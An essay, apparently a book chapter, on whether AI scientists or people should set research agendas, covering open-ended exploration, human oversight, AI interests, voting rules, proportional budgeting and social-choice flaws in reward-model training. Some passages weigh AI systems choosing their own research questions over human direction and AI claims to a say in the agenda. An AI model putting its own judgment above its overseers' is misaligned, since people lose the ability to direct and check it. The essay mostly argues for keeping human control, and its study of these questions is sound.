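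Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist who also works for Sony's AI laboratories, wants someone to build an AI scientist that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), he says it should be able to choose its own topics and explain why they are worth studying. Human scientists usually try to maximize the chance that a discovery will be significant, but Kitano's machine would test as many hypotheses as it could to maximize the chance of discovering anything, however minor.

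Kitano argues that some AI scientists should explore without first asking what the results would be worth. His first premise is that nobody can reliably tell which questions are significant, because a major discovery may depend on several earlier ones that looked worthless. A scientist who always takes the most promising next step will never make those earlier discoveries. His second premise is that machines could run thousands of seemingly low-value tests for years, which no research group could do.

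An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory once used far too high a concentration of a chemical by mistake and produced a strange thin film. Shirakawa investigated the film, and the work led to plastics that conduct electricity and to a Nobel Prize. An AI scientist could deliberately test concentrations that a chemist would consider absurd.

Kitano knows that this sounds inefficient, but he replies that people once thought the same about chess, and that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, became stronger than a version that had studied human games. He admits that science is harder, because the possible hypotheses have no clear limit, published data are often wrong and experiments are expensive. The expense seems especially serious, since even the Chalmers team, with its robots, had to leave nearly all its hypotheses untested. An exploring machine also has no rule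 for judging which findings matter, as Go has for deciding who won.

Kitano wants exploration alongside ordinary research. He describes a "Problem Solver" that works on what its owners value and an "Explorer" that searches where nobody has looked. He would start the search with molecular mechanisms in biology, so people would still choose the area. He expects the owner's intentions to influence the machine even if an institution lets it run freely.

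### When a goal gets in the way

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that pursuing an ambitious goal directly can prevent people from reaching it. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person has to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backward.

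They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A program repeatedly altered the small neural networks that steered the robots and bred new networks from the ones with the highest scores. In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In another, it scored higher the farther it finished from where other robots had finished, and the goal didn't affect its score.

| Maze | Solved by rewarding closeness to the goal | Solved by rewarding novelty |
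| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with dead ends near the goal | 3 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs |

Picking robots at random solved the hard maze four times, and rewarding them for getting close to the goal did no better. But rewarding novelty almost stopped working once the outer walls were gone, because a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Science also has plenty of new findings with little value, and an AI rewarded for novelty could spend years on them, for example by looking for new relationships between patients' surnames and their missed appointments.

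Lehman and Stanley applied the same reasoning to human achievement in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. A *Review Essay* on the book mentions vacuum tubes, which engineers first used to detect radio signals. Decades later, the early computer ENIAC needed about 18,000 of them, but someone trying to build a computer in 1900 would hardly have started with radio receivers. Lehman and Stanley accept that modest goals often work. They distrust consensus, because people disagree about which steps are interesting, and a committee that waits for agreement will miss many of them.

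All this is an argument against fixed goals, but it supports letting an AI choose only if the AI is also better than people at spotting which steps are worth keeping. There is some evidence that it isn't. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) used the same kind of maze, but let people pick the most promising robots from those that novelty search had produced. This worked three to four times as well as novelty search alone.

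Stanley and Lehman now work at Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI-run laboratories. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a description of its system in which the model "gets to ask the next set of questions". But Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) says that people will still need to set priorities and allocate resources. It also describes a team member who once interned at a synthetic diamond company, which used machine learning to improve its recipes and threw out batches that looked poor. He kept studying one odd batch, and the rejected diamonds turned out to be the ones the company needed. Stanley's team reasonably takes this as a lesson about fixed goals, but a person, not the machine learning system, noticed that the batch was worth studying.

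### Predicting what people want

The argument from prediction starts from what people value, which Kitano's Explorer would ignore. It goes roughly like this:

1. Publicly funded research should serve what people value, or would value if they thought about it.
2. Funders are poor judges of this because they rarely ask the people affected.
3. An AI could learn people's values and predict their priorities more accurately.
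4. So people would get more of what they value if the AI chose.

The second premise is fairly strong, since funders have often ignored patients' priorities even when they had a list of them. There is less evidence for the third. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies whether "digital twins", AI models of individual people, can predict those people's views on policies they haven't yet rated. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes a study that created more than 50,000 AI voters to estimate how abstainers would have voted in 363 scenarios drawn from local budgets and national elections. Errors in the estimates did less damage under voting methods designed to be fair than under ordinary majority voting. Elections and local budgets also give people familiar options. It is probably much easier to predict whether someone wants a new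 playground than how they would divide money between immunology and soil science, since they may have no opinion on the second question until someone explains it.

La Caixa, a funder in Spain, already uses AI more cautiously. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that the funder has language models score its proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two human experts for a quick look. It rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak.

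King thinks an AI can estimate how much an answer would reduce scientific uncertainty or help other experiments, but can't determine by itself which human needs should come first. An AI that could predict people's priorities well enough might not need to, because it would be reporting their priorities instead of forming its own.

### Announcing the winner

The computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni are willing to assume that the predictor is perfect. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), they also assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, but they still think that people should decide which questions matter.

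They compare setting research priorities to holding an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction couldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think research priorities get their authority in a similar way. Like Kitcher, they hold that people settle what is significant by deliberating about it, so an AI that skipped the deliberation would leave out part of how a community forms its priorities.

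The analogy works better for some choices than others. Voters have a strong claim to choose a government because it can tax and imprison them, but few people would feel wronged if a computer decided which beetle's genome to sequence next. Heidari and Mohseni accept that deliberation takes a lot of time and effort, and that people can delegate many routine choices. Their argument is therefore strong for decisions like how a country divides its research budget between cancer and clean energy, but it is weak for routine ones, such as which of 40 alloys a laboratory tests first.

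Heidari and Mohseni's other argument is that human direction provides a check that doesn't depend on the system being judged. Suppose an AI chooses a research program, carries it out and then reports that the program served people's values well. If the AI has misunderstood those values, its report will probably reflect the same misunderstanding. People who have worked out their own priorities can compare the report with them. Heidari and Mohseni say this check would matter less if someone could independently verify that the AI was reliable and had the right aims, but the argument from self-government would be just as strong.

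People could die if human direction of research delayed a cure. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands why it works, as they still do with lithium. This answers the worry that waiting for human understanding would slow things down, but people might still deliberate carefully and send the laboratory after the wrong disease. Heidari and Mohseni admit that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. They want people to set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, adopt the better ones for reasons they can state, and overrule the AI openly if they disagree.

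### A perfect predictor and a captured panel

Suppose a regional health fund has $10 million a year to spend, and three of the five people on its panel have been paid consultants for a company that makes knee implants. The panel gives $7 million to research on implants. An AI predicts that if the region's residents spent a month learning about the options, they would give $6 million to childhood asthma and $1 million to knees. Assume for now that the AI is always right about such things.

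The election analogy doesn't justify this panel's decision. The residents didn't elect the panel and had no part in its discussion, so neither a fair process nor a good result supports the decision. If the only options were the panel and the AI, the AI would be the better choice.

Heidari and Mohseni would say there are other options, because the failings of current practice are a reason to include more people in deliberation. The region could publish the prediction, replace the three consultants and bring the residents together for the month. That seems right, but it takes time, and someone has to spend this year's money. Following the AI's prediction for a year, with the residents free to overturn it, would be better than letting the panel's decision stand.

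There might not be one correct prediction. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that a group has no will apart from some procedure for expressing it. The residents might favor asthma if they heard from parents first, and knees if they heard from surgeons. A perfect predictor could forecast the result in each case, but someone would still have to choose the procedure. Some residents might also change their minds on learning what the AI expected them to want. Revel and Pénigaud would use such predictions to help people see where they might agree, but would not make them binding.

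In "Franchise", a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. If the computer is accurate, the other citizens may get the leader they would have elected, but they can no longer find out whether they did.

The health fund would have the same difficulty. It could check the AI by having residents deliberate on a random tenth of the fund's decisions and comparing their choices with the AI's predictions, so it would still need some real deliberation. The implant company might also try to influence whoever trains or instructs the AI, which could be harder to detect than three consulting contracts.

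### A question that nobody values yet

In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, but the crystal turned out to be a new kind of ordered solid, now called a quasicrystal, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. An AI that perfectly predicted what people valued in 1982 would have had no reason to spend money studying crystals that were thought to be impossible.

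The arguments for letting an AI choose conflict. Kitano wants a machine that sets aside what people currently value, while the argument from prediction depends on one that follows those values closely. One AI could do some of both, but someone would have to decide how much of each.

Today's models probably wouldn't make good explorers, either. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) think a model trained on the published literature would probably have discarded Shechtman's result because it contradicted everything else. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, the models converged on similar ideas. They attribute this partly to training that rewards the answers people prefer.

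In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents tried to rediscover the findings of an existing paper and proposed 24 further questions. One of the paper's authors scored 75% of these questions 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they focused too much on minor details. This is one person's opinion, and Stanley might reply that important steps often look dull at first. But the agents also favored easier questions, which is a weakness in exploratory research.

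People sometimes fund an important question without knowing that it is important. Azoulay and Li's *Scientific Grant Funding* describes a US National Science Foundation grant to Ronald Rivest, then a young professor at MIT, for work on "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used the money to develop RSA, an encryption system that later helped secure online commerce. The foundation's staff only had to trust Rivest with a vaguely titled project, without foreseeing online shopping.

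Whether exploring on Kitano's scale is worthwhile depends heavily on the price of a test. Suppose one neglected question in 10,000 leads to something worth $50 million. The search is worthwhile at $2,000 per test, when a success costs $20 million on average, but not at $20,000 per test, when a success costs $200 million. Nobody knows the real odds, partly because people tell stories about the laboratory accidents that led to Nobel Prizes and forget the ones that produced nothing useful.

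### A small share to spend freely

A laboratory could act on Kitano's argument by letting its AI scientist choose, for example, 5% of the experiments, within an area and safety rules set by people. The maze results suggest that the AI would need such limits to find anything useful. Kitano also wants strict ethical guidelines for highly autonomous systems, because they could discover something dangerous.

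On a strict reading, Heidari and Mohseni would object, because they recommend that a named researcher answer for every question an AI pursues and give reasons for endorsing it. Nobody could do that for an Explorer, since the aim is to include questions that no one can justify individually. But Heidari and Mohseni present this rule as a default that each field can adapt. A researcher could instead defend the Explorer's share of the experiments as a whole, because a few of the questions may matter later and the laboratory can accept getting nothing from the rest. If the people who control the budget agree to this in advance and can end it, they are still directing the research. This defense would be much less convincing if the share were 60% of the experiments.

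The AI could also revise its goals as it worked. The system in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) keeps a collection of objectives and adds to it during the search. It had accumulated 42 objectives and 414 designs for problem-solving programs. It gives less weight to objectives that disagree with the rest, which may remove bad ones but could also suppress the unusual aims that a free share should protect.

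The laboratory should find out whether its AI chooses better than chance. It could pick another 5% of its experiments at random from the same list of hypotheses, and later ask experts to judge all the results without knowing how the experiments were chosen. If it runs 1,000 experiments a year, each method gets 50. If one experiment in 100 leads to something valuable, there is about a 60% chance that a set of 50 will produce nothing valuable, so the laboratory would learn very little by itself. Forty laboratories could together run 2,000 experiments of each kind and expect about 20 successes from the random ones. That would be enough to notice if the AI did twice as well, though they might have to wait years to know which results were valuable.

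### Does science need this at all?

Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor of preventive medicine at Northwestern University, doubts that science needs autonomous AI. In Newsday, he argues that claims about lower costs often leave out the expense of building the systems, supervising them and redoing work after their mistakes. He thinks climate change should be addressed through better policies and conservation, since people already know enough to act. He expects AI developers and infrastructure owners to benefit most. He prefers "AI in the loop", where people do the research and AI helps to check and strengthen it.

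Hosseini's preference for checking makes sense when scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test. His argument about climate change is less convincing. Scientists may not need more data to show that people are warming the planet, but a cheaper way to store solar power would still help. A machine could also study subjects that few people work on, such as trachoma, without displacing much human research. Someone could accept a machine that runs trachoma experiments by itself and still agree with Hosseini that people should choose which disease it studies.

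Tan (2025) claims in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that without human judgment discovery "loses its meaning, its purpose, and its worth". Tan argues that what counts as an important problem reflects human needs; a tree, for example, doesn't care about climate research. Tan concludes that people can't delegate the choice of problems to machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. A malaria drug is valuable because people need it, and it would cure them just as well if a random number generator had picked the molecule. Tan's better argument is that human attention is limited. If AI systems wrote millions of papers, scientists might never notice the few real breakthroughs among them. That is a good reason for people to select from what machines produce, and probably to limit how much the machines produce.

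Research can also benefit creatures that have no opinion about it. For example, dogs benefit from research on rabies vaccines.

### Could research be for the AI?

If research can serve dogs, it might one day serve AI systems too. Heidari and Mohseni hold that science exists to serve human ends, and they leave open whether an AI could have ends of its own that science should serve. But they point out that communities decide who counts as a member and have changed their minds about this before.

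An AI has interests only if things can go well or badly for the AI itself. Many philosophers think this requires the capacity to feel something, while others think desires of the right kind could be enough. Having a goal doesn't by itself give a system interests, since a thermostat has a target temperature, but a cold room isn't bad for the thermostat. AutoDiscovery earns a reward when it finds a surprise, and there is no good reason to think it is worse off when it doesn't.

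There is no agreed test for whether a machine has feelings. An AI's own statements are weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who often say they are curious or afraid, and its developer can train it to claim or deny feelings.

The choice of research would also have to affect those interests. If AI systems could suffer, they would have a clear interest in research on what causes their suffering and how to prevent it. It's less clear that an AI could have an interest in learning how galaxies form. It would have to care about the answer, and it might keep asking only because its developers trained it to. That training wouldn't rule out that it cares, though, since people didn't choose the causes of their curiosity either.

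Even if an AI had real interests, they would be hard to weigh. A company could train a model to want more research on the company's products, then run a million copies of it. If each copy's wishes counted as much as a person's, the company could take over the agenda by renting more computers. Any fair rule would have to prevent that without dismissing the copies' suffering, if they could suffer.

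Having interests at stake also doesn't give anyone the right to decide. Ethics committees consider the welfare of laboratory mice without giving them a say in which experiments are run. Unlike mice, an AI could explain what it wanted and argue for it, as the children in the cancer partnership did. If its interests were real, people would have good reason to listen, and perhaps to fund some research for its benefit. But it would need a further argument to claim control over research that everyone else pays for and is affected by.

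## How can conflicting values be combined into one agenda?

Even if people keep control of the agenda, they will disagree about what should be on it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara run a laboratory with an AI scientist, which could next study heart disease, batteries or a rare muscle disease in children. Ann ranks heart disease first, batteries second and muscle disease third. Ben ranks batteries first, muscle disease second and heart disease third. Cara ranks muscle disease first, heart disease second and batteries third. If they vote on two programs at a time, heart disease beats batteries with the votes of Ann and Cara, batteries beat muscle disease with the votes of Ann and Ben, and muscle disease beats heart disease with the votes of Ben and Cara. Whichever program they choose, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

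The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's isn't, and this gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the three start with A against B and put the winner up against C, C wins. If they start with B against C instead, A wins.

### Arrow's theorem

Other voting methods have problems too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining rankings can do everything people might reasonably ask of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the modern version. It covers any procedure that takes a ranking from each of a finite number of people, with ties allowed, and derives a collective preference. If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five of these conditions:

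1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.
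5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if nobody changes their ranking of two options relative to each other, the group's ranking of those two stays the same, even if people change their minds about a third.

An agenda-setter therefore has to give up at least one condition or ask people for more than a ranking. Hardly anyone would give up the third, because that would mean studying batteries when everyone preferred heart disease. A director who decides alone gives up the fourth. Relaxing the second slightly, so that ties needn't be consistent with one another, doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that some group would then get its way whenever its members agreed, and each member would have a veto.

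The first condition is easier to give up when the options can be ordered along a line. If the three people were deciding whether to reserve 5%, 20% or 50% of the budget for risky research, each would probably have a favorite and like the other options less the further they were from it. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, and the middle voter's favorite wins. Discussion before the vote can sometimes bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. But heart disease, batteries and muscle disease have no natural order, so this doesn't help with the hardest choices.

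Many clubs give up the fifth condition by using a Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher each voter ranks it. Voters can then help their favorite by dishonestly ranking its closest rival last, an objection Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly answered by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

The other possibility is to collect more information. If people grade each program as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and an odd number of them vote, ranking the programs by their middle grade satisfies adapted versions of all five conditions. This relies on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". People could also report how strongly they feel, but the economist Amartya Sen showed that this can get around Arrow's theorem only if the agenda-setter can compare one person's strength of preference with another's.

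### Sharing ten units of compute

Suppose a hundred people share ten units of computing time on an AI scientist. Sixty of them back program A, 30 back B and 10 back C. Each program has ten projects, and each project uses one unit.

The simplest rule is to fund the projects with the most votes. Every A project has 60 votes, so A gets all ten units, and the other 40 people get nothing. Hundreds of cities let residents vote on part of the public budget, according to *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025). *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) reports that the vast majority of these cities choose projects by vote totals.

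The method of equal shares, which computer scientists introduced in 2020, gives a very different result. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) explains the steps. The software credits each voter with an equal share of the budget and lets people who approve of a project pool their shares to buy it. It first buys the project whose cost its supporters can spread most evenly, deducts each supporter's payment, and repeats this until no remaining project is affordable to its supporters.

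Here everyone starts with a tenth of a unit. An A project takes a sixtieth of a unit from each of its 60 backers, so they can fund six. The 30 backers of B can fund three projects, and the 10 backers of C can fund one.

This result follows from a general guarantee, which *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) states exactly for voters who approve or disapprove of each project. Suppose a group all approve of the same set of projects, and the group's share of the voters is at least as large as the set's share of the budget. Then at least one member must approve of at least as many funded projects as the set contains. The backers of C are 10% of the voters and a C project costs 10% of the budget, so an agenda without any C projects would break the guarantee.

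Real budgets rarely divide so evenly. With 55, 32 and 13 backers, the groups could afford five, three and one projects, leaving one unit unspent. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that in real city elections the method spends only 45% of the money on average, so cities usually add a step to spend the rest. One option is to raise everyone's imaginary share slightly and rerun the method, repeating this until another increase would exceed the budget. Here, A's backers are the first to afford another project, and the result is 6, 3 and 1 again. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) proves that a computer can quickly find an agenda with a similar guarantee, give or take one project, even when people value projects to different degrees and the projects' costs differ.

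The method can also reward dishonesty. If the 10 backers of C among the original hundred people admit that they would also be happy with batteries, each battery project has 40 supporters. The software then buys four of them, and C's backers have nothing left for their own program, so the result is 6, 4 and 0. If they keep quiet about batteries, they get three battery projects and one on muscle disease.

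### When some people gain more than others

So far each person's support has counted equally, however much they need the research. Now suppose every A project gives each backer of A 5 points, every B project gives each backer of B 8, and every C project gives each backer of C 50, perhaps because the disease kills children. Nobody gains anything from the other programs. An A project is then worth 60 × 5 = 300 points in total, a B project 30 × 8 = 240, and a C project 10 × 50 = 500. A funder who wanted the largest total would spend all ten units on C, which only 10 people support.

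This could be the right choice, but the funder has to believe that one child's gain of 50 points is worth as much as ten heart patients' gains of 5 each. If the points are years of healthy life, that seems fairly reasonable. But it's much harder to find a scale that covers both a child's illness and a cheaper battery. The result also depends heavily on the estimate. If the children's estimated gain were 29 points instead of 50, their projects would be worth 290 each, and all ten units would go to heart disease. Anyone who knew the rule would therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate the gains from their preferred projects.

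Another option is to multiply everyone's gains instead of adding them. If the programs get a, b and c units, the product for all hundred people is (5a)⁶⁰ × (8b)³⁰ × (50c)¹⁰. It is largest at 6, 3 and 1, the same allocation as equal shares. The 5, 8 and 50 don't affect which allocation is best, because they multiply the product by the same amount for every allocation. The funder therefore doesn't have to compare one person's points with another's, though each person's scale still needs a meaningful zero. Multiplying also ensures that every group gets something when possible, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

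A funder could also try to do the best for whoever gains least. The answer is then 5, 4 and 1, which gives each heart patient 25 points and everyone else more.

| Rule | A | B | C | What the funder has to compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most votes | 10 | 0 | 0 | Numbers of supporters |
| Equal shares | 6 | 3 | 1 | Supporters and costs, but nobody's gains |
| Largest total gain | 0 | 0 | 10 | The size of different people's gains |
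| Largest product of gains | 6 | 3 | 1 | Each person's gains with their own zero |
| Most for whoever gains least | 5 | 4 | 1 | How much each person ends up with |

Equal shares seem the better starting point when the hundred people own the machine together and nobody can measure the benefits well. A health charity with a decent estimate of how many years of life each project would save has a good reason to care about the total. It should probably publish that estimate, since a change from 29 to 50 can move the entire budget.

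### Why dividing the budget helps

A single ranking makes disagreement worse because the program in second place may get nothing. A portfolio divides the money among several programs, so more people get something they want and the exact order matters less. People who would fight over whether heart disease research should come before battery research may care much less about whether heart disease gets five units of funding or six.

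Even a funder who cares only about total benefit will often prefer a portfolio, because the first project in a program usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose each project in a program is worth half as much as the one before it. The first C project is still worth 500 points, but the second is worth 250 and the third 125. Of the ten most valuable projects, three then come from A, three from B and four from C.

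Arrow's theorem still applies to portfolios, because people can disagree about them too. Suppose three equally large groups vote on how to divide ten units, and each cares only about its own program. A majority prefers (6, 0, 4) to (5, 5, 0), because the first and third groups both gain. A majority also prefers (0, 4, 6) to (6, 0, 4), and (5, 5, 0) to (0, 4, 6), so the preferences form a cycle. Equal shares avoids the cycle by settling what each person is entitled to before anyone proposes a division.

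Some projects can't be divided. If A were a single telescope that cost all ten units, equal shares would not fund it, because its 60 backers would have only six units between them. The hundred people could instead take turns over several years, or hold a lottery in which each program's chance matched its support. A lottery gives the 10 backers of C a fair chance, but at least 40 people will get nothing whichever program wins.

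Splitting the money can also be wasteful when the programs work against each other. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who is torn between a moral view on which more births are better and one on which fewer are better. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out, whereas buying malaria nets would be better on both views.

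A portfolio helps least when some people think a program is morally wrong. If 30 of the hundred object to experiments on monkeys, giving them three units for batteries doesn't meet their objection, because they want nobody to do the experiments. Equal shares would ignore that objection because it counts only support. Letting people vote against a program would take the objection into account, but a majority could then block research it merely found boring. It is probably better to settle what the laboratory may do to animals, or what risks it may take, before dividing the budget among the programs those rules allow.

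### What happens when an AI learns from pooled ratings

AI developers already have to combine conflicting preferences, mostly when they train models on human feedback. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair they are shown. The developer fits a "reward model" to these choices that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the effects of this method when people disagree.

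The usual formula assumes that the chance that someone prefers answer y to answer z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. It uses the same r for everyone, so the developer in effect treats disagreement as noise around one correct answer. Halpern and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the scores rank answers exactly as a version of the Borda count would, in which an answer does well if people usually prefer it to another answer drawn at random.

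Suppose a developer trains an AI scientist this way on the hundred people's opinions of research proposals. The 60 heart disease backers rank batteries second and muscle disease last. The 30 battery backers rank muscle disease second and heart disease last, and the 10 muscle disease backers rank batteries second and heart disease last. Heart disease wins 60% of its comparisons. Batteries win 40% against heart disease and 90% against muscle disease, for an average of 65%, and muscle disease averages 25%. Batteries therefore get the highest score, although 60 of the hundred people rank heart disease first.

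The next stage, training the model toward higher scores, can exaggerate small differences. In this example the fitted scores are about 1.17 for B (batteries), 1.03 for A (heart disease) and 0 for C (muscle disease). If the model originally proposed each program equally often, mild training would make 46% of its proposals about batteries, 40% about heart disease and 14% about muscle disease. With training ten times as strong, the shares would be 81%, 19% and less than one proposal in 100,000, even though C's backers had 10% of the votes. Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse.

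Technical choices can also change which program comes first. Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, which would put heart disease ahead of batteries because heart disease wins both of its contests. The number of similar proposals matters too. If the AI adds two rewordings of the battery proposal, people will be evenly split between any two versions of it. Each version's average then falls to 57.5%, and heart disease, still at 60%, moves into first place. Since an AI can reword its own proposals endlessly, this could easily happen by accident.

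In practice, a reward model can't set each answer's score separately, because it has to score answers nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues report that, under this constraint, the model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The result is mathematical and doesn't show how often this happens, but it means a developer can't assume that the trained model's rankings will match even unanimous opinion.

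The choice of raters also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model learns a hidden combination of their preferences rather than society's. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that training toward average preferences looks democratic but hides legitimate differences between groups.

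### Proposed repairs

Some repairs are fairly simple. A developer can give less weight to proposals that closely resemble others, so that adding a reworded copy has little effect, although someone still has to decide what counts as similar. The developer can also ask each person for two comparisons instead of one. Under certain assumptions, this can reveal enough about how strongly different people feel to let the developer choose a goal other than the Borda ranking. One comparison each isn't enough, because an indifferent population can give the same results as one that is bitterly and evenly divided.

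*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that lets developers openly choose such a goal, for example to try to help whoever gains least. It illustrates the consequences with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

Another repair, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. The developer trains the model to do at least as well as any rival model when people compare their answers. In simple cases this produces a "maximal lottery", a set of odds that no alternative would beat on average. For Ann, Ben and Cara, each program would have a one in three chance of being chosen, which seems fair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that cycles like theirs become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. A cycle matters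 less if it involves only proposals near the bottom of the list.

But the maximal lottery wouldn't protect the minority in the larger example. Heart disease beats every other program by majority vote, so it would get all ten units. The lottery handles cycles, but a developer who wants proportional shares needs a different method.

Training several reward models instead of one looks more promising. In 2025, Halpern and three of the same colleagues proposed training the models so that together they reproduce the disagreement in the ratings. An AI scientist could then draw on a heart disease model 60% of the time, a battery model 30% and a muscle disease model 10%. Personalization goes further by adapting the AI to each user, which works well for chatbots but can't settle what a shared laboratory should do.

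Developers rarely use any of this yet. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) finds that methods from social choice theory are rare in training on human feedback. It also notes that an existing way of collecting public input on a model's written principles has no formal guarantees. LaCroix thinks alignment is mainly a problem of governance, because people have to be able to contest whose values count. That seems right for a research agenda too, since a rule for dividing ten units is much easier to argue about in a meeting than a set of reward scores.

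### A parliament of moral theories

People can also disagree about ethics itself, and one person can be unsure which ethical theory is right. A foundation's director might think it 60% likely that only human welfare matters and 40% likely that animal suffering matters just as much. She could follow the theory she finds most likely, but then animals would never count. She could score each option under both theories and add the scores, weighted by each theory's probability, but she would need a common scale, which the theories may not share. A theory under which the stakes are enormous could also dominate her decisions even if she thought it very unlikely.

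*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a different idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The director imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, so here there are 60 delegates for humans and 40 for all animals. The delegates negotiate and then vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which prevents a fringe option from winning by luck.

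This trick works because the delegates are imaginary. A laboratory that built the parliament out of AI agents would have to either deceive the agents or actually hold the lottery.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea more precise by choosing the option with the largest product of gains, with each theory weighted by the director's confidence in it. One of their examples includes three options, scored first on a theory that counts all animals and then on one that counts only humans. A vegan leafletting campaign scores 20 and 0, eliminating a disease that mostly harms people but also harms some animals scores 15 and 9, and giving cash to poor communities scores 10 and 10. If the director is equally confident in both theories, and doing nothing scores 0 on both, the products are 0 for the leaflets, 135 for the disease project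 and 100 for the cash. The disease project is a sensible compromise, and choosing it doesn't require comparing one theory's points with the other's.

The main objection is that a parliament leaves most of its rules open, and the result depends on those rules. Another of their examples can be adapted to research. A laboratory has to decide whether to study asteroid defense or homelessness, and whether to experiment on monkeys. It is equally confident in two theories. Under the first, studying asteroid defense matters a great deal, and using monkeys is slightly better than not using them. Under the second, sparing the monkeys matters a great deal, and studying homelessness is slightly better than studying asteroid defense.

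| Decision | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids, with monkeys | 10 | −10 |
| Asteroids, without monkeys | 9 | 9 |
| Homelessness, with monkeys | −9 | −9 |
| Homelessness, without monkeys | −10 | 10 |

If the parliament considers both questions together, the delegates can trade, and the laboratory studies asteroids and uses no monkeys. If it takes the questions one at a time, the laboratory should toss a coin for each, according to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version. The average result is then 0 on both theories instead of 9, with a one in four chance of the option that is terrible on both. Combining more decisions gives the delegates more to trade, but Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament deciding everything at once would be too complicated to give much practical guidance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of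 adding up the theories' verdicts.

Kaczmarek and colleagues would replace the parliament with a market. Each theory gets a share of the budget in proportion to the director's confidence in it, and the theories' representatives can spend their shares separately or make deals. This is close to equal shares, with theories in place of voters, and it specifies what happens if the representatives can't agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues would also give a theory more influence over the decisions that matter most under that theory, which may help with the asteroid and monkey cases.

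The split of 60 and 40 delegates would also be hard to justify in a public laboratory. It reflects the director's own uncertainty, and a citizen who is certain that animals matter has no reason to accept it. The laboratory could instead average everyone's confidence in each theory, but it would then again have to combine the views of people who disagree.

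## Whose questions get left out, and what protects them?

Voting rules and bargains can weigh only the interests that someone brings to them. A neglected interest is one that research could serve but that gets much less attention than the need and the chance of success justify. Sociologists use a narrower term, "undone science", which *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) applies to research that funders ignore or leave unfinished even though social movements or other civic groups think it could benefit many people. Some neglected interests fall outside this definition because nobody has organized to demand the research.

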